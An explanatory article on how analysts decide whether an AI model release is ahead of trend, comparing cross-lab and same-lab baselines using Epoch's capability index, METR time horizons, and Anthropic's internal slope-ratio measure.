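# Choosing the baseline when judging whether an AI model release jumped ahead of trend

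## What it means for a model to be ahead of trend

An AI model is "ahead of trend" if it scores higher than you would expect from projecting earlier models' scores forward to its release date. Forecasters care about this because several such models in a row could be early evidence that progress is speeding up.

Analysts can disagree about how far a model is ahead of trend even when they look at the same test results. In spring 2026, some put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview many months ahead, while others put it about a month ahead, because they measured it against different earlier models. Seeing how much that choice can matter requires a scale for capability and a way to convert distance on that scale into time.

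### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, is poorly suited to measuring long trends. Models score near zero on it for a while, improve quickly, and then cluster near 100%, where their scores are too close to distinguish them. The research group Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model.

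The method resembles item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In the version that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out, each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which controls how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

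The same gain in ability raises a benchmark score much more in the middle of the curve than near the top. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 has an expected score of 50%. At 155 the expected score is 73%, and at 160 it is 88%. Going from 165 to 170 adds only three percentage points, because a model at 165 already answers almost every question correctly.

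Nobody knows the models' abilities or the benchmarks' difficulties beforehand, so a computer estimates them together by finding the values whose predicted scores come closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method needs different models to have taken some of the same benchmarks. If one model took an easy benchmark and a medium-difficulty one, and another took the medium-difficulty benchmark and a hard one, the benchmark they share links the easy one to the hard one.

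The resulting scale is arbitrary, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave each predicted score unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

Because the fit is joint, a model's score can change even when nobody has retested it. Suppose a new benchmark is so hard that every model fails most of it. Its estimated difficulty is then uncertain, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably sets such difficulties too high. When stronger models arrive and do well, the estimated difficulty falls, and the score of every model with a result on that benchmark shifts a little. Scores also shift when the method changes. In November 2026 Epoch replaced its statistical procedure with a Bayesian one. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new procedure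 gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Small technical decisions also matter. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed to the treatment of perfect scores, which are hard to fit because the logistic curve never quite reaches 100%.

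One index point represents nearly four weeks of progress at the recent pace. A revision that raises all recent models' scores equally also raises the trend, so it doesn't change which models are ahead of trend. But an uneven revision can move one model ahead of its neighbours, so it is safest to take the score and the trend from the same edition of the index.

Epoch intends the ECI to be linear, so that a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability justifies that reading, because none guarantees that one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. On his view, whether a release counts as a big leap depends as much on the measure as on the model.

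### Measuring in human working time

The other common yardstick, the time horizon, has a more concrete unit. It is measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and runs the model on each task about eight times. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes against the logarithm of the human time, as described in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

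A researcher at METR has stressed that a ten-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour in the task, not the time the model spends working alone, which is usually much shorter.

In March 2025 the longest time horizons were about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work in the same update that calls for judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

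The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, and at the recent pace the ECI frontier rises five points in a little over four months.

A single model's horizon is much less certain than the trend across models. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate. The main cause was a shortage of long tasks, which METR set out to fix in its November update. Errors in the human times are a separate problem. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either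 way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error that scales all the horizons by the same factor also scales the trend, so it distorts a comparison between a model and its predecessors less than it distorts the number of hours.

Equal multiples are also not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

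### From points to months

A trend line is a line fitted to earlier models' capability scores over time, and it gives an expected score for any date. A model's position is its own score minus that expected score. Since few readers have a feeling for ECI points, analysts usually divide by the line's slope to get time:

months ahead = (score − line) / (slope per year) × 12

The number of months doesn't depend on the scale's arbitrary unit, because stretching the scale tenfold multiplies both the distance and the slope by ten and leaves their ratio unchanged.

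Epoch AI published a table in September 2026 that allows a worked case. Its line runs through 13 record-setting releases, each of which scored higher than every model before it from any lab. All 13 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the first dates from September 2024. The line climbs about 14.2 points a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, when the line stood at 160.13, and the model scored 161.71:

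(161.71 − 160.13) / 14.2 × 12 = 1.3 months ahead

Put another way, the line reaches 161.71 at the beginning of June, about 41 days after the release.

GPT-5.5 Pro's 1.3-month lead over trend is based on an estimated score, though, and Epoch's 90% interval for that score runs from 158.95 to 164.88. If the trend line is held fixed, the model would be one month behind trend at the bottom of the interval and four months ahead at the top.

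Epoch also calculates the range where the next record-setting model should score if the trend continues. It refits the trend line to 500 resampled versions of the data and adds the usual scatter of models around it. For 23 April, the 90% range was 157.20 to 164.78. GPT-5.5 Pro would have needed a lead of nearly four months to exceed that range, so a lead of one month is ordinary scatter.

For time horizons, a model's lead in months is the number of doublings between it and the trend line, multiplied by the doubling time. The choice of slope therefore has a large effect, since a faster trend makes the same lead shorter in months. A model with twice the expected horizon is 3.6 months ahead at the current rate, but would be seven months ahead at the seven-month doubling time that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

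### Choices behind the figure

"1.3 months ahead" looks like a property of GPT-5.5 Pro. Much of it depends on decisions about the other models.

The largest decision is which models to include when fitting the trend line. Epoch's cross-lab frontier line uses only models that beat every earlier release from any company. An own-lineage line would use only one lab's successive best models. Cross-lab lines can also differ in which models they include. Epoch's includes GPT-5.5 Pro and the later Claude Fable 5, both of which pull the line upwards. Refitting it to the 11 record-setting models that came before GPT-5.5 Pro gives an expected score of 159.4 and a slope of 13.4 points a year, and increases GPT-5.5 Pro's lead from 1.3 months to 2.1. Epoch also fits a separate line to the non-reasoning models that held the record between March 2023 and February 2025. Extended to April 2026, that line reaches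 only about 143, which puts GPT-5.5 Pro 35 months ahead. No one would seriously judge a 2026 model that way, but it shows how much the lead depends on the choice of models, since GPT-5.5 Pro's score is the same in all three calculations.

How far ahead of trend a model appears also depends on the date assigned to it. Most charts use the public release date, when a model became generally available, but labs sometimes hold a finished model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for months before March 2023. If an analyst dates one model a month earlier and leaves the other models' dates unchanged, that model gains a month on the trend even though its score is the same.

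Analysts also have to decide how to treat the frontier between releases. A trend line rises every day, while the running best, the highest score any model has reached so far, stays flat until a model beats it. On 22 April 2026 the running best was 158.55, set by GPT-5.4 Pro seven weeks earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.16 points higher, which is equal to 2.7 months of progress at the trend's pace and twice its lead over the trend line.

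### Step, position and slope

That last comparison runs together two claims that are easy to confuse. A model can be a big step up from the one before it without standing far above the trend, since the size of the step depends on how good the previous record-holder was and how long ago it came out. Epoch's table has cases of every kind:

| Model | Release | Points above previous record | Points above line | Months ahead |
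|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.03 | 1.65 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.29 | −2.15 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.77 | −1.01 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 1.3 |

OpenAI's o1 made the largest step in the series, nearly twice that of GPT-5.5 Pro, but the two models are almost equally far above the trend line. Part of o1's step only caught up with the trend, because the model before it was slightly below trend and had come out three months earlier. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous record by a clear margin but was still about a month behind trend, because the earlier records were low for their dates.

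A lasting change of slope is a separate claim, and it takes many models to support it. Epoch AI makes this claim about reasoning models, whose frontier line rises 14 points a year, against 6 for non-reasoning models. The slope ratio, which is the later rate divided by the earlier one, is therefore a little over two. The slope can increase without any single release looking remarkable, if ordinary gains come closer together. The speed-up may be narrower than one general index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the measures showing it are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training by trial and error works best.

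A one-off jump and a change of slope can look identical at first, and only later models can show which one happened. Suppose the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year. A new technique might lift it by five points at once, after which the old pace resumes, or the pace might double. After four months, the frontier would be about five points above the old trend line in either case. After a year, it would still be five points above the line in the first case but 14 points above it in the second.

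The argument over Anthropic's recent progress is about how much of it was a one-time jump and how much was a steeper trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at the company were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence included scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph with different subsets of the models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data quite well. METR's assessment is evidence against a jump alone, but it doesn't establish how much of the doubling was a single gain that will not repeat, which a forecaster who extends the steeper line needs to know.

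Epoch was more guarded about a single release that month. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and above the level predicted from the trend for reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues reported both comparisons and said that AI's contributions to AI research could be accelerating progress. They also noted that the score was "just one data point" for judging whether the slope of the trend had changed.

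## The case for comparing a release with the best models from every lab

Epoch AI judged Claude Fable 5.2 against a cross-lab frontier line, which runs through the models that beat every earlier release from any company. METR's main time-horizon trend also follows the leading models of several labs. The best argument for this baseline is that people who ask whether a model has jumped ahead usually want to know whether AI can now do things it couldn't do before. A government preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, has to plan for the best model an attacker can get, and it matters little which lab built it.

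Meta's recent progress would look like a leap on a chart of Meta's models alone. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) scored 133.0, and Muse Spark, released a year later, scored 152.6. Meta gained 19.5 points in a year when the frontier gained about 14. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 153.1 in November 2025, so Muse Spark didn't advance the frontier of general capability. It moved Meta from about ten months behind the frontier to six. Someone who wants to know whether Meta's own research has sped up would need a different baseline.

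With the frontier line, analysts also don't have to decide which model succeeded which. Product names are a poor guide to that. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 after GPT-4.5, and the two have almost the same score. The frontier line requires only a score and a release date for each model, so nobody can choose a flattering predecessor after seeing the result.

The frontier mostly reflects one lab's releases, though. OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-setting reasoning models, Google made two and Anthropic one. Comparing a new OpenAI model with the frontier will therefore often give a similar answer to comparing it with OpenAI's own earlier models. The choice of baseline matters most for labs that have been behind.

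Here, "what AI can do" also means what it can do on benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, which included the two models at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch set for an employee.

### How Epoch builds the line

Epoch starts by keeping only the record-setting releases. If a lab releases several versions on the same day, only the best one counts. GPT-5.5 scored 158.67 in April 2026, just above the standing record of 158.55, but it isn't on the list because GPT-5.5 Pro came out the same day with 161.71.

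Epoch does this separately for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It counts every model up to and including GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. This misclassifies GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, but the error is harmless because GPT-4.1 was far from setting a record.

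This leaves 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Five of the ten are on the list only because of the split, because a reasoning model already had a higher score when they came out.

Epoch then fits a straight line to each group by ordinary least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. With t as the number of years since the first model in the group, the two lines are:

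reasoning: expected score = 137.3 + 14.2 × t

non-reasoning: expected score = 123.0 + 6.4 × t

These are the slopes that Epoch rounds to 14 and 6 points a year.

The last step is the 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model. For each of 500 resampled versions of the index, d, Epoch fits a line with intercept a and slope b, and measures how widely the models scatter around it, s. Together these give a bell-shaped distribution for the next record-setting score at date t. Epoch uses Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution and so allows for the small number of models. It then averages the 500 distributions:

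F(ECI | t) = (1/500) × Σ F_ν((ECI − a_d − b_d t) / s_d)

Here F is the probability that the next record-setting model scores no higher than a given value, and F_ν is the corresponding probability for a standard t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, where ν depends on the number of models in the fit. The interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

The interval is wide. For 19 November 2026, the September line was at 168.28 and the interval ran from 164.72 to 174.38, or from three months behind trend to five months ahead. A model four months ahead of trend would fall inside it, so a score within the interval is only weak evidence that nothing unusual has happened. The calculation also assumes a straight trend and doesn't allow for the chance that the pace has changed since the last model in the fit.

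The list of record-setting models can change when Epoch AI revises its scores. An earlier edition put GPT-5.2 two points below Gemini 3 Pro, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was a quarter of a point above. The best model can also differ by field. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took the overall record with 166 but scored 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. GPT-6 Astra would therefore not have set a record on a frontier line for software.

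### GPT-5 and its possible predecessors

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and people disagreed at once about whether it was a big advance. Much of the disagreement came from comparing it with different models. This is how it looks on the September 2026 scores:

| GPT-5 compared with | Points gained | Months between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 23.8 | 28.8 | 9.9 |
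| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 12.4 | 5.3 | 28.1 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2.9 | 3.7 | 9.5 |
| o3-pro (June 2025) | 2.5 | 1.9 | 15.7 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are GPT-5's obvious predecessors by name. OpenAI's main reasoning model before GPT-5 was o3, and o3-pro, a version that uses more computation on each answer, held the record.

Epoch AI used GPT-4, the previous major version, as the baseline for GPT-5. It compared the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements in both cases on the benchmarks people cared about at the time. It called this approach naive.

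Ho and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to illustrate the pace of the frontier. On their scale, which uses much smaller numbers than the ECI, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, while the frontier gains about 0.55 a year. By that comparison, GPT-5 was about a year of progress ahead of a model only five months older.

In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Wildeford compared GPT-5 with rivals from the same summer and judged it a small step forward. It scored in the same range as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on PhD-level science questions, and it did not beat Grok 4 on two tests of abstract reasoning. Its gain on very hard mathematics problems was "in line with the trend".

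Some of the press went further and took GPT-5 as a sign that AI progress was stalling. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* blamed expectations for that story. GPT-4 had been a huge improvement on GPT-3.5, which was useful as little more than a proof of concept. Anyone who hoped for another improvement that large, and then compared GPT-5 with models a few months old, was bound to be disappointed.

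Dividing each gain by the time it took doesn't settle the matter. The last column of the table runs from 9.5 points a year to 28.1, so GPT-5 could pass for a slowdown or a doubling of the pace. The trouble is that any comparison with a single model depends on that model's own distance from the trend:

gain beyond trend = (GPT-5's distance above the line) − (predecessor's distance above the line)

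GPT-4.5 was 6.2 points below the reasoning line at release, which accounts for half of GPT-5's 12.4-point gain over it. The other half is what the trend normally adds in five months. o3 was 1.4 points above the line, so progress from o3 to GPT-5 looks slow. The frontier line averages over 13 models, so it depends much less on any one of them. On the day of GPT-5's release, the line was at 150.07 and GPT-5 scored 150.00. GPT-5's score is a round number because of how Epoch sets its scale, but its closeness to the line is a real result, because the other models determine where the line passes.

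Time horizons have the same problem. METR measured a horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5, about 26 times GPT-4's but only one and a half times o3's and a quarter longer than the previous record, set by Grok 4. The uncertainty range for GPT-5, 67 to 271 minutes, included the estimates for both o3 and Grok 4.

### Which models belong on the same line

The frontier line removes the choice of predecessor, but Epoch's version replaces it with a choice of peer group. GPT-4.5 scored 137.63. On its release date the non-reasoning line stood at 135.55 and the reasoning line at 143.82, which gives two verdicts on one model:

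against non-reasoning models: (137.63 − 135.55) / 6.4 × 12 = 3.9 months ahead

against reasoning models: (137.63 − 143.82) / 14.2 × 12 = 5.2 months behind

Both answers are correct, but they address different questions. The non-reasoning line is the right comparison for judging whether conventional training was still improving models in early 2025, and GPT-4.5 did well on it. But GPT-4.5 added nothing to the frontier of what AI could do, because o1 had scored five points higher ten weeks earlier.

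The argument for ignoring which company made a model also applies to how the model works. An attacker or an employer who doesn't care who made a model won't care whether it reasons at length either. On that view, GPT-4.5 was behind the best models, and Epoch's non-reasoning line after September 2024 shows progress in one technique while the best models used another.

An alternative is to fit a single line through the 18 models that beat every earlier model of either kind. This line rises 13.6 points a year and also puts GPT-4.5 about five months behind. But it fits the early models badly, with GPT-4 nine points above it, because it extends the fast progress of 2025 back into a period when the frontier was moving slowly. Epoch's split accounts for that change of pace, but it requires someone to decide which group each model belongs to, and the frontier line was supposed to avoid that kind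 of judgement. The problem has not come up since early 2025, because every record-setting model since then has been a reasoning model. It would return if a new technique produced a separate group of models with its own trend.

### Records tend to be lucky

A release sets a record when its measured score is the highest so far. Measured scores contain errors, so the highest of several is probably above that model's true score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

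Suppose that five labs release models with exactly the same true ability, 150 points, and that each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Epoch's intervals imply errors of about one to two points for recent leading models, so 1.5 is realistic. The five scores would typically be close to 148.3, 149.3, 150.0, 150.7 and 151.7. The highest of five draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.163 on average, so the expected record is:

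150 + 1.163 × 1.5 = 151.7

That overstates the leading model by 1.7 points, or about a month and a half of progress, when all five are equally good. The second model also has a one-in-two chance of outscoring the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of scoring highest so far, and so on. On average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.3 of the five releases would set a record without any progress.

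Real models do improve, and luck matters less when each improvement is large compared with the error. At the recent frontier, each improvement is about the same size as the error. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top spot on the index changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in February 2024, and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. The frontier line rises 1.9 points in that time.

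Some records were much closer than that. o3-pro beat o3 by 0.45 points, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29. If each score has an independent error of 1.5 points, a model that leads by 0.45 points is the better one only about 58% of the time. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence that o3-pro was better than o3, though there are other good reasons to think it was.

Selective reporting can have the same effect. Some of the results behind the index come from developers, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose results that make their models look good. To limit this, it runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards.

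This bias doesn't much affect a comparison between one record-setting model and the trend line. If luck raises every record by about 1.7 points, it raises the line by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same. The bias matters more for a model that didn't set a record. A release with the same true ability as the record-holders would look a month and a half behind trend because nobody selected it for its high score.

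Luck could also change the slope of the trend line if the number of competing models changed. The expected overstatement is 0.8 points with two equally good models and 2.3 points with ten. If the field had grown from two to ten between September 2024 and June 2026, the slope would be about 0.8 points a year too steep. That is a small part of the difference between 6 and 14 points a year, so luck can't explain why progress looks faster among reasoning models. Errors were also larger in the early years, when models had fewer tests in common, which would have inflated the early records more and made later growth look slower.

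An analyst could avoid the winner's curse by choosing the models in advance, for example by taking each lab's flagship regardless of its score. But the analyst would then have to decide which models are flagships, and part of the case for the frontier line is that it avoids such decisions.

### Leaving out the model under judgement

A model with a high score pulls up any line fitted after its release and so looks less exceptional, as GPT-5.5 Pro did. For a straight line, the size of this pull depends only on the dates:

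h = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here n is the number of models, t is the date of the model in question and t̄ is the average date. If a model's distance from a line fitted without it is r, its distance from a line fitted with it is (1 − h) × r. The first and last models have the most influence on the line because they are furthest from the average date. A new release is always the last model, so the problem is near its worst for the releases people argue about.

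GPT-4.5 is the last of the ten non-reasoning models, and its leverage, h, is 0.235, so including it in the fit closes nearly a quarter of the gap between its score and the trend in the other nine. Refitting to those nine models lowers the expected score from 135.55 to 134.91 and the slope from 6.4 to 5.8 points a year. GPT-4.5's lead grows from 3.9 months to 5.6, partly because each point corresponds to more time at the lower slope.

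For GPT-5, the same correction changes almost nothing. A line through the five record-setting reasoning models that came before it rises 14.4 points a year and gives an expected score of 150.5, so GPT-5 was half a point, or about two weeks, behind trend. The verdict that it was on trend therefore doesn't depend on later models. But five models support only a loose forecast. The 90% range runs from 146.5 to 154.5, so GPT-5 could have been three months ahead of or behind trend without counting as unusual.

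Epoch AI follows the same principle when it compares different shapes of trend, such as a straight line and an accelerating curve. It scores each on how well it predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. The equivalent for a single release is to set the trend line before the model comes out.

### Two models at 174

Epoch's September line meets that condition for the releases of late 2026, because its last model is Claude Fable 5 from June. In November Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 174, level with Claude Fable 5.2. The line for 19 November stood at 168.3:

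(174 − 168.3) / 14.2 × 12 = 4.8 months ahead

None of the 13 models used to fit the line was that far ahead of it. The score is still just inside the 90% interval, which reached 174.4 that week. Fable 5.2 is even closer to the boundary. If we date it to 9 November, it was 5.2 months ahead, and the top of the interval was 173.9. A published score of 174 could be anything from 173.5 to 174.5 before rounding, so rounding alone could put either model on the other side of the boundary.

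A bigger problem with the comparison is that the scores and the line come from different editions of the index. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1 in the September table and 162 when Lee wrote about GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had 166 in that article and 169 by the time Fable 5.2 overtook it. New test results and November's change of method could both have contributed. If leading models score one point higher in the later edition than in September's, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead falls to 4.0 months. If they score three points higher, as GPT-6 Astra does, the lead falls to 2.3 months, which puts the model well inside the interval.

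So GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were probably between two and five months ahead of the cross-lab trend. That is a good result for both, but it doesn't show that either broke from the trend. A cleaner test would refit the line to the November scores of the earlier models and leave out the two models being judged. Leaving them out matters because adding Fable 5.2 to the 13 models, at its published score, would raise the slope from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year and cut its lead from 5.2 months to 3.2.

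The step from GPT-6 Astra is more reliable, since 169 and 174 both come from the later scores. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reported a clear gain on a separate index, with GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Fable 5.2. The two scales have different units, so the matching five points are a coincidence.

Under Epoch's rule, GPT-6.2 Astra may never appear on the frontier line, because Fable 5.2 reached 174 first and a model that only equals the record doesn't set one. Astra's score is still useful evidence that Fable's wasn't a lucky measurement, since another lab's model reached the same level within weeks. The two scores aren't fully independent, though, because a misjudged benchmark could raise both.

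## The case for comparing a release with the same lab's earlier models

A cross-lab frontier line is a poor guide to whether one company's research is speeding up. If a lab eight months behind the leaders doubled its pace, it would gain one month on them every month and need eight months to set its first record. The frontier line would not show the speedup until then. Epoch AI's September line includes only one Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5 from June 2026, so it shows almost nothing about how fast Anthropic was moving before then.

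A trend line drawn through one lab's models bends as soon as the lab produces a model better than you would expect from its earlier ones. That makes it the natural choice for questions about the lab rather than about AI in general. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz looked at Anthropic's chart of its own models and judged that comparing Claude with Claude was the correct approach.

A lab can test its own models more evenly than anyone can test the models of a dozen companies. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make the training code for a small language model run faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the document of test results published with the model, explains that past runs had used different processors, which distorted the timings. Anthropic re-ran the test for ten Claude models on fixed hardware. Claude Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from 42-fold to 61-fold,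 while that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, stayed at about 30-fold. The measured step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview therefore grew from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2. Testing inside one lab isn't automatically consistent, but Anthropic was able to correct the error for all ten models because it had access to them, including Mythos Preview, which an outsider without access could not have re-tested.

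A lab comparing its own models can also include ones the public never gets. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws in important software. By September 2026 it had two more models, known only as Model 1 and Model 2, that it had no plans to release publicly. A lab can also use tests it has never published, which other people can't train on or argue about online. However, nobody outside the lab can check the result, and a lab that watches its internal tests closely may end up improving its models more on those tests than in general.

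### A threshold about the pace of progress

Anthropic had a specific reason to track its own pace. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for AI that automates research. Models would cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic's shorthand for such an acceleration is two years of progress in one. The company worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in that loop.

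Anthropic used to rule out the possibility that a model was transforming research by giving it a set of automated research tasks, since a model that failed them could hardly be doing so. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them, so its *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced a measure of the company's overall pace. A faster pace doesn't show that AI is the cause, because more staff, more computing power and better tools can all speed up a lab. But if the pace hasn't changed, Anthropic reasoned, it can be fairly sure that AI hasn't accelerated it.

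However, overall progress could stay on its old trend line even if AI contributed more every year, because other sources of progress could be contributing less. Anthropic's later statements suggest that this may have happened. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company's internal use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress. If that is right, progress would have slowed without AI, and a straight line hides AI's contribution. A straight line does still show that the observed pace hasn't doubled.

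### How Anthropic built its index

The measure uses the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, which adapts Epoch AI's code for the Epoch Capabilities Index and keeps its statistical model of ability and difficulty. In April it covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The two sources have only a few tests and models in common. A small error in those few results could shift all the Claude scores relative to everyone else's, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with Epoch's. Such a shift would affect comparisons between Claude models much less.

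Anthropic draws its trend using each Claude model's score at its best-performing settings, and includes only models that beat all earlier Claude models. This applies Epoch's rule for record-setting releases to a single company. Only eight Claude models qualified up to and including Opus 4.6, in February 2026, but Anthropic argued that the trend had been steady enough for a real departure to stand out.

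For each score, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The range was wide for Mythos Preview because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since a different but equally reasonable set could raise or lower the model's score. It kept the set its staff already tracked and acknowledged that this was also a choice.

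### Why the slope ratio ran from 1.86 to 4.3

Anthropic then fitted two straight pieces to the frontier, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this three times, with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The resulting slope ratios ran from 1.86 to about 4.3:

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
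|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model left to set the later slope, and it came just two months afterwards. Dividing a jump by a very short time gives a very steep line. If the later piece starts on the old line and has only one model on it, the ratio is:

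slope ratio = 1 + J / (b × T)

Here J is the model's distance above the old line in points, b is the old slope per year and T is the time since the breakpoint in years. Later in April, Anthropic put J at 5.8 and b at 13.6. Opus 4.6 came out 61 days before Mythos Preview, which gives:

1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × 0.167) = 3.6

That is below the 4.28 in the table because the scores and the fit had changed slightly in the meantime. The same 5.8-point lead a year after the breakpoint would give a ratio of only 1.4. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the later segment covers more than four months and must also pass near Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was on the old line, the least-squares slope ratio is about 1.9, close to Anthropic's 1.86.

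So a single jump, with no change of pace before or after it, can produce the whole range of ratios. The two figures in the table mostly reflect how many months the fit spreads the jump over, so they aren't rival estimates of how much faster Anthropic was getting.

Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio changed. It also refitted the whole index as of each past release date, using only the data available then. This second check was sensible because if every Claude model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new, another break at Mythos Preview would not have been unusual. Anthropic didn't give the ratios from this check, so readers can't tell how often past models produced false alarms. It did write that the size of the bend varied significantly across the datasets and methods it tried.

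### Why Anthropic did not blame AI for the bend

Because of the bend, Anthropic could no longer use the measure to rule out a speed-up, and it had to explain why the threshold hadn't been crossed. Its main reason was that its staff had used Mythos Preview heavily and didn't find it close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic also gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't caused the acceleration.

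Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people who had made the advances, and they reported no significant help from the models available at the time. These interviews are the company's most direct evidence, but also the hardest for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic shared more detail only with external reviewers. Interviews are also better at detecting an idea that came from a model than at adding up thousands of small time savings in coding and debugging. The argument covers only "the gains we can identify", which may not be all of them.

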